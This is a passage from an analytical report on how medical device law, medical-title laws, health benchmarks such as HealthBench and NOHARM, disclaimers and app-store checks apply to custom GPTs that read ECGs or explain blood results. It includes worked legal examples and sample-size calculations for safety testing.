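California has since addressed such cases in the January 2026 law that Winters cites. As Tech Justice Law quotes it, the law extends existing bans on unlicensed use of medical titles to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses them in its advertising or functions. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Calling a chatbot "Dr. Heart, MD" would probably break the law. "AI Cardiologist" is less clear, because "AI" indicates that no human is involved, but "cardiologist" may still imply a medical licence. Chu and colleagues found professional titles on hundreds of GPTs, so this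 uncertainty could affect many builders, and also OpenAI if hosting a GPT counts as deploying it.

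## Medical device law applied to a chatbot that reads ECGs

Medical device law is meant to make companies show that a product works before patients use it, whereas lawsuits decide who pays after someone has been hurt. Suppose a hobbyist using a pseudonym has published a free custom GPT called "My ECG Expert". Its description reads, "Upload your ECG and find out what your heart is doing. For information only. Not a medical device." The hobbyist has not applied for approval, which is normal, since Chu and colleagues found no approved GPTs. Moving the chatbot to a plugin when OpenAI retires custom GPTs would make no difference, because the rules depend mainly on what a product is for.

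### Whether US law treats it as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The law defines a device as an article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease (quoted in the FDA's *General Wellness*, 2026). Some software is exempt.

The FDA considers a maker's own account along with its other statements, the product's design and how the product reaches users when judging what the maker intended. The name "My ECG Expert", the invitation to upload an ECG and the hidden instruction to name the rhythm all suggest that the chatbot is meant for diagnosis, and only the last two sentences of the description suggest otherwise.

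In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a system that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
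3. It gives or supports recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

My ECG Expert fails the first condition because the FDA counts an ECG waveform as a pattern, and detecting a heart rate or an arrhythmia in it as analysis. Sending a screenshot doesn't avoid the problem, since even an image not taken for a medical purpose counts as a medical image if software analyses it for one. If Anna instead measured the gaps between her heartbeats and typed in the numbers, this would almost exactly match one of the FDA's examples of a device, software that takes five consecutive gaps from a heart monitor's data and recommends follow-up for a possible irregular rhythm.

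The chatbot also fails the third condition, because its users are patients. According to the guidance, software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. This condition also excludes many chatbots that do not read ECGs. For example, a single potassium result is ordinary medical information, but a chatbot that tells a patient what to do about it is still not exempt.

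The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk products for patients. One example in its policy on mobile apps is software that uses a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise patients when to see a doctor.

If the hobbyist added "for doctors only" to the description, the chatbot would still analyse a waveform, and it would also have difficulty meeting the fourth condition. The FDA recommends telling doctors how the developers built and tested the algorithm and what data they used, but a hobbyist doesn't know what data OpenAI used to train the base model. Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because a doctor in a hurry can't check its reasoning.

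Under the January guidance, the FDA no longer enforces device requirements on software that gives only one recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. In their March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that urgency no longer counts against software under the third condition but still does under the fourth. Neither change helps a chatbot that fails the first condition.

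Applied to five versions of the chatbot, the FDA's guidance would probably lead to these results:

| What the chatbot does | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Reads an ECG image for a patient | Device |
| Reads an ECG image for a doctor | Device |
| Recommends treatment to a patient, based on a cardiologist's written report | Device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules |
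| Lists treatment options for a doctor, based on the same report | Not a device, if the doctor can check the reasoning |
| Charts a user's pulse during exercise, without mentioning disease | Not a device |

A chatbot that only translates the cardiologist's report into plain English is harder to classify under medical device law, because an explanation is not necessarily a recommendation. But patients often then ask what they should do, and the chatbot's answer could be a recommendation.

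### The wellness policy and the WHOOP warning

The fifth version is not regulated as a device because device law does not cover software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease. The FDA also loosened its wellness policy in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA changed both guidance documents without first seeking public comment, and that its commissioner said they would "cut unnecessary regulation".

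Under the new policy, a wearable that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can count as a wellness product only if the estimate is solely for wellness and the maker has validated it. But the FDA lists ECG recording and analysis devices among the products that do not qualify. A wellness product may suggest that a professional's opinion could be helpful, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. A chatbot that followed this rule could not tell Anna that she might have atrial fibrillation.

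The best-known recent dispute over the boundary concerned WHOOP, which makes fitness bands. One feature estimated the wearer's blood pressure each day, and WHOOP had no clearance for it. The company argued that the feature was for wellness. It wrote in a blog post that the feature "is not a medical device and cannot diagnose or manage medical conditions", according to The FDA Group, a consulting firm that is not part of the FDA.

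The FDA rejected that argument in its warning letter *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (14 July 2025). It reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of how it is labelled. It also cited the feature's colour-coded gauge and evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension despite the disclaimers. The agency warned that a reading that was too low could falsely reassure someone and delay treatment.

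Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the FDA's approach aggressive. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that WHOOP would not disable the feature. The FDA closed the case eleven months after the warning letter. Krueger (2026), in *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, wrote that the agency did not intend to enforce device rules against the feature, given WHOOP's changes and the new wellness policy.

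The policy that helped WHOOP would not help My ECG Expert, because it still excludes ECG analysis. WHOOP also treated ECGs differently from blood pressure. RegDataLab's *QDA — Electrocardiograph Software For Over-The-Counter Use Class II* shows that the company obtained clearance for an ECG feature in April 2025, three months before the warning letter.

### What clearance would require

WHOOP's ECG feature belongs to an existing category for consumer software. The FDA's order *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) placed this category in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use*, covers software that creates, analyses and displays ECG data and can help identify arrhythmias. The rule itself states that the device "is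 not intended to provide a diagnosis", so a builder does not avoid regulation by writing "this is not a diagnosis".

Software in this category must meet special requirements. Clinical tests must measure its sensitivity, along with either its specificity or the share of its alarms that are correct. Other tests must show that ordinary users can interpret the result and know when to seek care. The labelling must describe situations in which the software may perform poorly. These requirements cover several steps where Anna's reading went wrong, including her decision to cancel the appointment. Her watch's own ECG software would have needed this kind of clearance, but the screenshot cut off the software's label, so she relied entirely on an uncleared chatbot.

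Most makers of class II devices have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That would be difficult for My ECG Expert, because cleared ECG apps typically choose from a few fixed labels, whereas a language model can write anything. The FDA might therefore require the fuller review it uses for new types of device. When MedTech Dive asked after August 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI, but none with generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images.

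A further problem is that OpenAI can replace the base model. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for views and does not change any rules. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA expects the device's manufacturer to evaluate the finished product, even if another company supplies the base model. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in that model, for instance through contracts. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with the agency for device makers to use in their applications.

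A start-up that sells a wrapper might negotiate such a contract. A hobbyist has only OpenAI's standard terms, so even if the FDA cleared My ECG Expert, the chatbot people used a few months later might not be the one the agency had reviewed.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also depends on intended purpose, but defines it more by what the manufacturer writes on the label and in the instructions for use, promotional material and clinical evaluation. For a custom GPT, this would include the name and description, so "Upload your ECG and find out what your heart is doing" would count against the hobbyist.

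The regulation's Rule 11 determines the risk class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed heart attack can kill, which points to class III. However, EU guidance gives an app that analyses a user's heartbeat and helps a physician make a diagnosis as an example of class IIb. In all three classes, a notified body, which is an independent organisation, must check the device before sale.

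These rules cover products offered online to people in the EU, so an American builder is not exempt. A hobbyist who earns nothing from a GPT might have a better defence, because the regulation defines supplying a device as doing so "in the course of a commercial activity". That definition includes free devices, so the defence would not help a start-up that gives away an app to attract subscribers.

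An AI medical device that a notified body must assess also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its provider must manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would leave most AI requirements for medical devices to device law. A simpler duty, to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, has applied since August 2026.

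The delay doesn't give My ECG Expert until 2028 to comply, because the Medical Device Regulation already applies.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 regulations that follow older EU law. Its regulator, the MHRA, considers a general-purpose language model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if someone adapts it or directs it towards a medical purpose. Writing instructions for a custom GPT to read ECGs seems a clear case of directing a model towards a medical purpose. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

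Australia's regulator, the TGA, similarly holds developers responsible for a product with a medical purpose if they build a language model into it. The TGA exempts some decision-support software, but not software that analyses medical images or signals, or software for patients. My ECG Expert would therefore not qualify for the Australian exemption, for the same two reasons that it would not qualify for the American one.

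### When a disclaimer can change the result

A disclaimer is more persuasive if the product has a believable non-medical use. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the EU's highest court considered a system that recorded the brain's electrical activity but that its maker had not intended for medical use. The court ruled that such a system is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. WHOOP's disclaimer failed in the United States even though the company also claimed a non-medical purpose, which suggests that the same disclaimer could be more effective in Europe.

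A GPT that teaches students to read ECGs might benefit from this reasoning. Its statement that it is not for patients would be credible if it used only its own practice tracings and refused uploads. If it accepted any ECG, the statement would hold only if users obeyed it or the model enforced it. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, models often failed to keep to such limits.

My ECG Expert has no comparable use, because its description invites people to find out about their own hearts. Deleting that invitation would remove some of the evidence of a medical purpose. The FDA could still rely on the chatbot's design, but if the builder also gave the GPT a vague name and no description, a regulator would first have to discover that it reads ECGs. Strict rules about wording can therefore encourage builders to tell users less about what a chatbot does.

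### Why regulators struggle to reach builders

WHOOP was easy for the FDA to contact. The agency knew the company's address and the name of its chief executive, met with the company twice and reviewed its website, but the case still took almost a year after the warning. Ogundoyin and colleagues' audit found more than 3,000 builders with only one medical GPT each. Many may live outside the United States, and the FDA might need OpenAI's help just to learn their names. The WHOOP letter lists penalties including seizure, injunctions and fines, but a builder who wrote a page of instructions has no physical product to seize and can publish the instructions again under another name.

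Regulators also can't easily tell which GPTs most need their attention. Builders don't see users' conversations, so they are unlikely to learn of a heart attack their GPT missed, much less report it.

OpenAI would be a more practical target because it can identify account holders and remove many GPTs at once, but it is less clear whether device law makes OpenAI responsible. The FDA's policy on mobile apps does not treat an app store as a manufacturer if it only distributes other people's apps. OpenAI does more than that because it also runs the model that reads the ECG, but the hobbyist decided to use the model for ECGs. No FDA decision seems to have settled how responsibility is divided in such a case.

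MedTech Dive states that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. That may be true of a general chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use, but if the claim also covers a chatbot advertised as an ECG reader, it is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own ECG examples.

### Laws against implying a medical licence

A law on medical titles is easier to enforce because an official can often find a violation by reading a chatbot's store page. Under California's AB 489, the January 2026 law that Winters cites, each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the state boards that license health professionals can enforce the law.

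The law covers a chatbot's functions as well as its advertising. Renaming "Dr. Heart, MD" would not be enough to comply if its instructions still told it to introduce itself as a cardiologist. The legal status of the common prompt "You are an experienced cardiologist" is less clear, since users never see it. The legal risk increases if the chatbot repeats the claim in an answer. A builder could check for this by asking the chatbot about its qualifications.

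My ECG Expert probably complies with AB 489, because "expert" is not a licensed title. The law would not stop it from misreading Anna's ECG, because it regulates how chatbots present themselves rather than how accurate they are. Even a chatbot with excellent test results could break the law by calling itself a doctor. Other states have passed narrower laws. Oregon bars AI from using nurses' titles, and Nevada prohibits AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care.

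### Approval and access to information

The argument for regulating ECG chatbots as devices is that they do the same job as software that already needs clearance. If Samsung must test its ECG app before people rely on it, exempting a chatbot rewards its maker for skipping the tests. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist quoted by MedTech Dive, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health.

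Groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is plausible for OpenAI, but much less so for a hobbyist with no labelled ECGs and no access to the model's weights.

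One objection to requiring approval is that it would deprive people of useful information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. A clinical study and an application would cost far more than most builders of free chatbots could pay, so many of these chatbots would shut down, including those that help people understand scan reports written in medical language.

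This objection is strong for chatbots that explain reports, where the evidence of benefit is fairly good and error rates are low, but much weaker for chatbots that read ECGs. If nearly all of a chatbot's heart attack alarms are false, as GPT-5's could be among ordinary users, people would lose little by losing those readings.

If My ECG Expert were banned, people could still upload their ECGs to ordinary ChatGPT, which may run on the same model but has no instructions to ask about chest pain or reject a cropped picture. A rule based on intended purpose would then restrict the builder who openly offers ECG interpretation, but not the general chatbot that provides it without advertising it.

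The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging each function by how strongly the software directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. By that test, explaining a cardiologist's report would usually carry less risk than telling someone with chest pain that their ECG is normal, whichever chatbot did it. But Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices. The FDA received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice on how to regulate, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA released its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance took years to follow.

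## Proposals for testing medical chatbots and informing their users

New device rules for generative AI may take years. Meanwhile, researchers and AI companies have developed ways to test medical chatbots, and auditors of the GPT Store have proposed telling users more about the chatbots. Most of the tests score written answers to written questions, so they don't cover the ECGs or photographed blood results that users would upload.

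### What the existing tests measure

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), published in 2025, is a checklist of what researchers should report about their methods when they study chatbots that give health advice. It does not score the chatbots. For example, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, reports the models, the query dates, the source of the questions and how the researchers judged the answers. Such details would have helped readers of the ECG studies, who cannot tell whether two chatbots with almost the same name were the same tool.

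Researchers can use CHART for configured chatbots as well as general ones. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, a study of root canal treatment, included two configured chatbots, ScholarGPT and MedGebra, and tested them on three dates in July 2025. But it describes ScholarGPT only as built on "OpenAI's GPT-4 architecture", which could mean any of several models, so a study can follow the checklist and still leave readers unsure which model it tested.

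A well-reported study may also have a narrow scope. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* put 61 written questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots, one message at a time. It did not assess diagnosis, whether patients would understand the answers, or what patients would do next.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, gives each model a score. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop its 5,000 health conversations. The model being tested writes only the reply to the user's last message, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each conversation has its own marking scheme, which adds points for what a good reply should contain and deducts them for harmful content. Another language model, GPT-4.1,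 marks the replies.

Suppose a user's potassium is 6.1, and the scheme gives 10 points for advising same-day care, 6 for asking about medicines and kidney disease, and 4 for a clear explanation. A reply that explains the result clearly and asks about medicines and kidney disease, but doesn't advise same-day care, gets 10 of 20 points. A reply that only advises same-day care gets the same score, though it is much safer.

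Average scores can also hide unreliable answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average. They were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. OpenAI's claim that its models outscored physicians also calls for caution because, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* notes, doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions.

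In April 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT configured for health workers, together with a benchmark called HealthBench Professional. The benchmark's tasks cover patient care, documentation and medical research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, compared with 48.1 for its base model, GPT-5.4, and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

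The difference of 10.9 points is rare evidence of what configuration can add, because most studies test either the product or the base model, not both. But OpenAI designed both the test and the product, and the test covers clinicians' tasks, not patients'. Scores from different companies also may not be comparable. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) describes a deduction for long answers, which would otherwise gain points by mentioning more things, so a score with the deduction can't be compared with one without it.

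### NOHARM and errors of omission

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes NOHARM, a benchmark that measures how much harm could result if someone followed a model's advice and did nothing else. Researchers built it from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. It has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten variants of each case with changes to details that should not affect the advice.

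For each case, the researchers compiled a list of possible actions, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, and 7 and 3 mild harm. Ratings between 3 and 7 are uncertain. The scoring weights severe errors at 24, moderate ones at 8 and mild ones at 1.

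For example, a patient might need an urgent repeat blood test (9), a change of medicine (8) and a follow-up appointment (7). A chatbot that recommends only the last two has named two thirds of the right actions, but its weighted share is 9/33, or 27%. The final score is the harmonic mean of this share and the weighted share of the chatbot's own recommendations that were appropriate. If both recommendations were appropriate, the chatbot would score 2 × 1 × 0.27/1.27, or about 43%.

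Following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A test that checks only for false statements would miss most of these errors, and it would also miss a chatbot's failure to ask Anna about her weak hand.

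These figures are not injury rates. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The questions also came from doctors, who had already decided which details mattered.

*IatroBench* (2026) provides further evidence that omissions matter. Four of the six models tested averaged below 0.5 for harmful advice, while the averages for harmful omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28. Claude Opus graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so its own omission score of 0.79 deserves some caution.

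NOHARM covers 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The clinical tools did better overall. Many of them seemed to do worse when the researchers added their own prompt, probably because the builders had already written suitable instructions. AMBOSS, a medical information company, reports that its tool got the top score, 86.15%. Doximity, a network for physicians, also advertises its result in a post by its chief medical officer (Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*).

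The researchers tested most systems through programming interfaces. They also tested some products by hand, and these scored lower. One company said its product was being updated and asked for a repeat, so *First, do NOHARM* reports both results. An ordinary user could not have known about the update.

ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which hosts NOHARM, also requires a programming interface. The builder of a wrapper can provide one, but OpenAI does not offer one for custom GPTs.

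| | What it measures | Does it test the configured product? | Does it include raw health signals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHART | How fully a study reports its methods | If the researchers choose one | If the researchers choose them |
| HealthBench | One reply in a prepared conversation | Usually only the base model | No |
| HealthBench Professional | Replies to clinicians' tasks | Yes, ChatGPT for Clinicians, along with its base model | No, written conversations |
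| NOHARM | Potential harm from advice on written cases | Yes, some clinical tools | No, text only |

None of these would show whether a custom GPT can read a photographed lab report or whether its users would then make a safe decision.

### A minimum test for a GPT that explains blood results

A reasonable test of a custom GPT that explains blood results to patients would start with real lab reports in the forms people upload, such as PDFs and phone photographs, with the patients' consent and their names removed. The reports should come from several laboratories because units differ, so that a glucose of 5.5 millimoles per litre may be reported as about 99 milligrams per decilitre. They should be unpublished, so that they can't have been in the base model's training data. A few should contain misleading results, such as a high potassium caused by blood cells that burst in the tube.

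Before the test, doctors would write down what a safe answer to each report must include and what would make an answer dangerous. An answer could be defined as dangerous if it could lead a sensible person to delay urgent care, stop a necessary medicine or do something else harmful. Omissions have to count as errors, because otherwise a chatbot that explains an urgent potassium result well but doesn't say it is urgent would pass.

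The tester would phrase questions as a patient would and let the GPT answer freely, since making it choose from lettered options changed the results in the retest of the ChatGPT Health vignettes. If the GPT asked a question, the tester would answer from a prepared list of facts about the patient. Two doctors would then grade the answers independently, and a third would settle disagreements.

Testers would need to submit each report in several new conversations, perhaps five, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. A cautious rule would fail the chatbot on that report if any of the five answers was dangerous.

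The builder would also need to test the GPT with lay users. One group could interpret the reports with the GPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, and both groups would say what they would do next. If 30% of people made an unsafe choice with ordinary ChatGPT and 20% did with the GPT, a trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the £2.25 per person that Bean and colleagues paid in the Oxford trial, 580 participants would cost about £1,300. The builder could not replace the participants with simulated patients, who made much better decisions than real people in that trial.

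The whole test has to use one version of the GPT. The builder should save the instructions and files and record the date, the model and its settings. The model's name is not enough to identify the version, because two versions can share a name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT on 6 August, while the July version with the same name kept running in other OpenAI products. Paying users also got a slider for how much effort the model puts into an answer, so a builder would have to test at least the lowest setting. The same update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, two weeks after OpenAI had named it as the model for free users of its new health feature.

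A chatbot needs to be retested whenever its base model changes, though the builder of a custom GPT may be able to do this only after the switch. The builder can reuse the reports from the earlier test if they have stayed secret and the builder has not adjusted the instructions to fit them. Otherwise, the builder needs new reports.

### How many cases are needed

If a GPT makes a dangerous error in 5% of cases, the probability that it makes none in n independent cases is 0.95ⁿ. That probability is still 36% with 20 cases and first falls below 5% at 59 cases (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). A builder who tests 59 different cases and finds no dangerous errors can rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

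If the test does find errors, it needs more cases to rule out the same rate:

| Cases with a dangerous error | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 4 | 181 |

The builder has to choose the row before testing starts. Adding cases after each failure until the results look good gives the builder more than one chance to pass, so the 95% figure no longer holds.

A larger test is also less likely to fail a good chatbot. A GPT with a true error rate of 2% would pass the 59-case test only about 30% of the time, but the 181-case test about 70% of the time.

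A chatbot with a perfect score on 59 cases could still have a dangerous-answer rate just under 5%, or almost 50 dangerous answers for every 1,000 people with similar results. Ruling out a 1% rate would take 299 cases without an error. But 5% is a useful first threshold because some general models have failed to stay below it. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models gave unsafe answers to 5–13% of 222 patient questions.

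All 59 cases should be ones where a mistake could be dangerous. If only one in 20 blood reports needed urgent attention, 59 randomly chosen reports would include only about three urgent ones. The builder therefore needs 59 urgent reports, and a separate set of harmless ones to count false alarms. Even then, the result applies to urgent reports as a group, so a GPT could interpret potassium results well and still have a high error rate for a condition that appeared only twice in the test.

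Testing a chatbot on several versions of one case provides less information than testing it on the same number of independent cases. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, with 11 versions of each case, and versions of the same case tend to produce similar scores, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. A standard way to adjust for this is to divide the number of tasks by 1 + 10 × the correlation, which means the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases.

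Even a large test may also reveal little about a chatbot's safety for patients if clinicians do the testing. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that OpenAI had clinicians test ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations before releasing it, and that physicians rated 99.6% of the responses as safe and accurate. But clinicians know which details to give, so this figure is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would serve a patient with a photographed lab report.

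Testing the blood test GPT on 59 urgent and 59 harmless reports, with five conversations per report, would take 590 conversations. Ogundoyin and colleagues could send about 100 prompts every three hours, so collecting the answers would take less than a day if each conversation needed only one prompt. Grading the answers would cost more, about $5,900 for 39 hours of work, if two doctors each spent two minutes on every answer and earned $150 an hour. That is a lot of money for a hobbyist with a free GPT, though not for a company that sells medical advice.

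### Disappearing disclaimers

Disclaimers are much cheaper than testing, but newer models have tended to include fewer of them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin to models released between 2022 and 2025. They submitted each question and image three times and searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional.

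For questions, the share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included a disclaimer in only 9.6% of its answers about test results, and the four models from 2025 included none in that category.

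Sharma and colleagues report that the share of image responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. That year, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave almost none, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The average for the four models is about 10%, so the share roughly halved.

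The researchers used programming interfaces, so they did not count warnings that an app displays outside the answer, such as ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes. They also did not count advice to consult a doctor. Anna already knew she was talking to a machine, so that advice might have helped her more than a reminder that she was.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. They did not test whether disclaimers change what people do, and there seems to be no direct evidence on this. A general disclaimer may have little effect. WHOOP's did not stop some customers from monitoring their hypertension, and the same sentence under every answer can't help a user tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trial could test this by giving people the same incorrect reading with no warning, a general warning or the chatbot's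 measured error rate, then counting how many would still see a doctor.

### What a store page could tell users

Ogundoyin and colleagues want OpenAI to show users a dashboard with each GPT's purpose, compliance and known risks. OpenAI is about to retire custom GPTs, so any such rules would have to apply to the plugins that replace them and to other companies' catalogues.

OpenAI could enforce a ban on professional titles with little effort by automatically searching names and descriptions for words such as "cardiologist". Builders could get around the search by using a name like "CardioSense" and a picture of a stethoscope, or by putting the title in the hidden instructions, so OpenAI would also have to ask each chatbot about its qualifications. The ban should still allow a real cardiologist to state their profession in a builder profile if OpenAI has checked it.

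Naming the builder would help someone like Anna, who might otherwise never learn whom to sue. OpenAI would have to pay for identity checks, and some hobbyists would stop publishing rather than attach their names to a free tool. As a compromise, OpenAI could verify the builder's identity, display a pseudonym and give the real name only to a court or regulator. A dishonest builder could still register through a shell company or another person.

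Showing the base model and the date it last changed would take OpenAI almost no effort, since it already knows which model is answering. OpenAI should fill in both itself, because a builder might forget to update them or prefer to keep the name of a better model. The date matters as much as the name now that two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol exist. Only the company that runs a wrapper can supply these details for it, and an outsider would struggle to check them.

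Test results would be the most useful addition and the most expensive. Builders who tested their own chatbots could easily manipulate the results by choosing easy cases, or by repeating the test and publishing only the best result. A builder with many GPTs could also have some pass by luck. If all 690 medical GPTs from the store's most prolific builder had a true error rate of 5%, about 33 would pass an independent 59-case test.

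An independent tester with secret cases could prevent most of this. NOHARM released 30% of its cases and built two systems to exploit them. One had the public cases and their recommended answers in its prompt, and the other was a small medical model fine-tuned on them. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the secret ones.

OpenAI would have to give the tester access, display the result and remove it when the base model changed. Testing could be limited to the most used medical GPTs, since testing all of them this way would be too expensive. Ogundoyin and colleagues found only 121 with 10,000 or more conversations. Grading their answers would cost about $700,000, at $5,900 per GPT, not including any trials with lay users. Regulators could require similar tests of wrappers, which OpenAI's store rules do not cover.

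Requiring working privacy policies is simpler. A program can check every link when a builder submits a GPT and again each month, and Ogundoyin and colleagues recommend rejecting GPTs whose disclosures are invalid. Builders could respond with a copied template or a link to another company's policy, which seven of the audited GPTs already had, so OpenAI would also need to check that each policy names the right service and covers what happens to health data. Two builders built 45 of the 97 GPTs without a usable policy (35 and 10 respectively), so contacting them might fix nearly half of the cases.

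### Automatic checks before publication

Reviewers can find forbidden promises in a GPT's description, but they have to converse with the GPT to see how it behaves. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) showed how a platform could automate such conversations. Their program searched the GPT Store and sent each GPT five prompts through ChatGPT's website. GPT-4o wrote the prompts to fit each GPT's description and judged the answers against a detailed version of OpenAI's rules. One violation was enough for a GPT to count as non-compliant.

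Rodriguez and colleagues tested 782 GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and 58.7% broke a rule at least once. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs. The evaluation cost $10.06, or about 1.3 cents per GPT, while they estimate that five minutes of human review would cost about $1.25. At these rates, checking all 6,233 medical GPTs would cost about $80 automatically or $7,800 by hand, so money does not explain why so many apparent violations remain in the store.

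The judge agreed with a human on 39 of 40 test answers (97.5%). By the method used in the sample-size calculation, its true error rate could be as high as about 11%. All 40 answers were replies to direct requests. When prompts hid the request in a story, three human reviewers agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict, so the researchers excluded those prompts. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tests chatbots against organisations' own rules, also found that error estimates depend on which family of models is used as the judge.

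None of the 782 GPTs was medical. Rodriguez and colleagues write that medical GPTs would need experts to confirm the automatic verdicts. It is much easier to tell whether a chatbot has agreed to act as a user's girlfriend than whether it has missed an urgent potassium result. An automatic check could still flag a GPT that diagnoses from a cropped screenshot, claims to be a doctor or fails to send a patient with chest pain to emergency care. A clinician could then review the flagged GPTs, which is close to the mix of automatic and human review that Ogundoyin and colleagues recommend.

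Builders could evade these checks by publishing a harmless version and rewriting the instructions the next day, so OpenAI would have to repeat the check after every edit. They could also leave the description blank. Rodriguez and colleagues had to exclude 19 GPTs without descriptions because their program had nothing to base its prompts on. A platform could refuse to list any GPT without a description.

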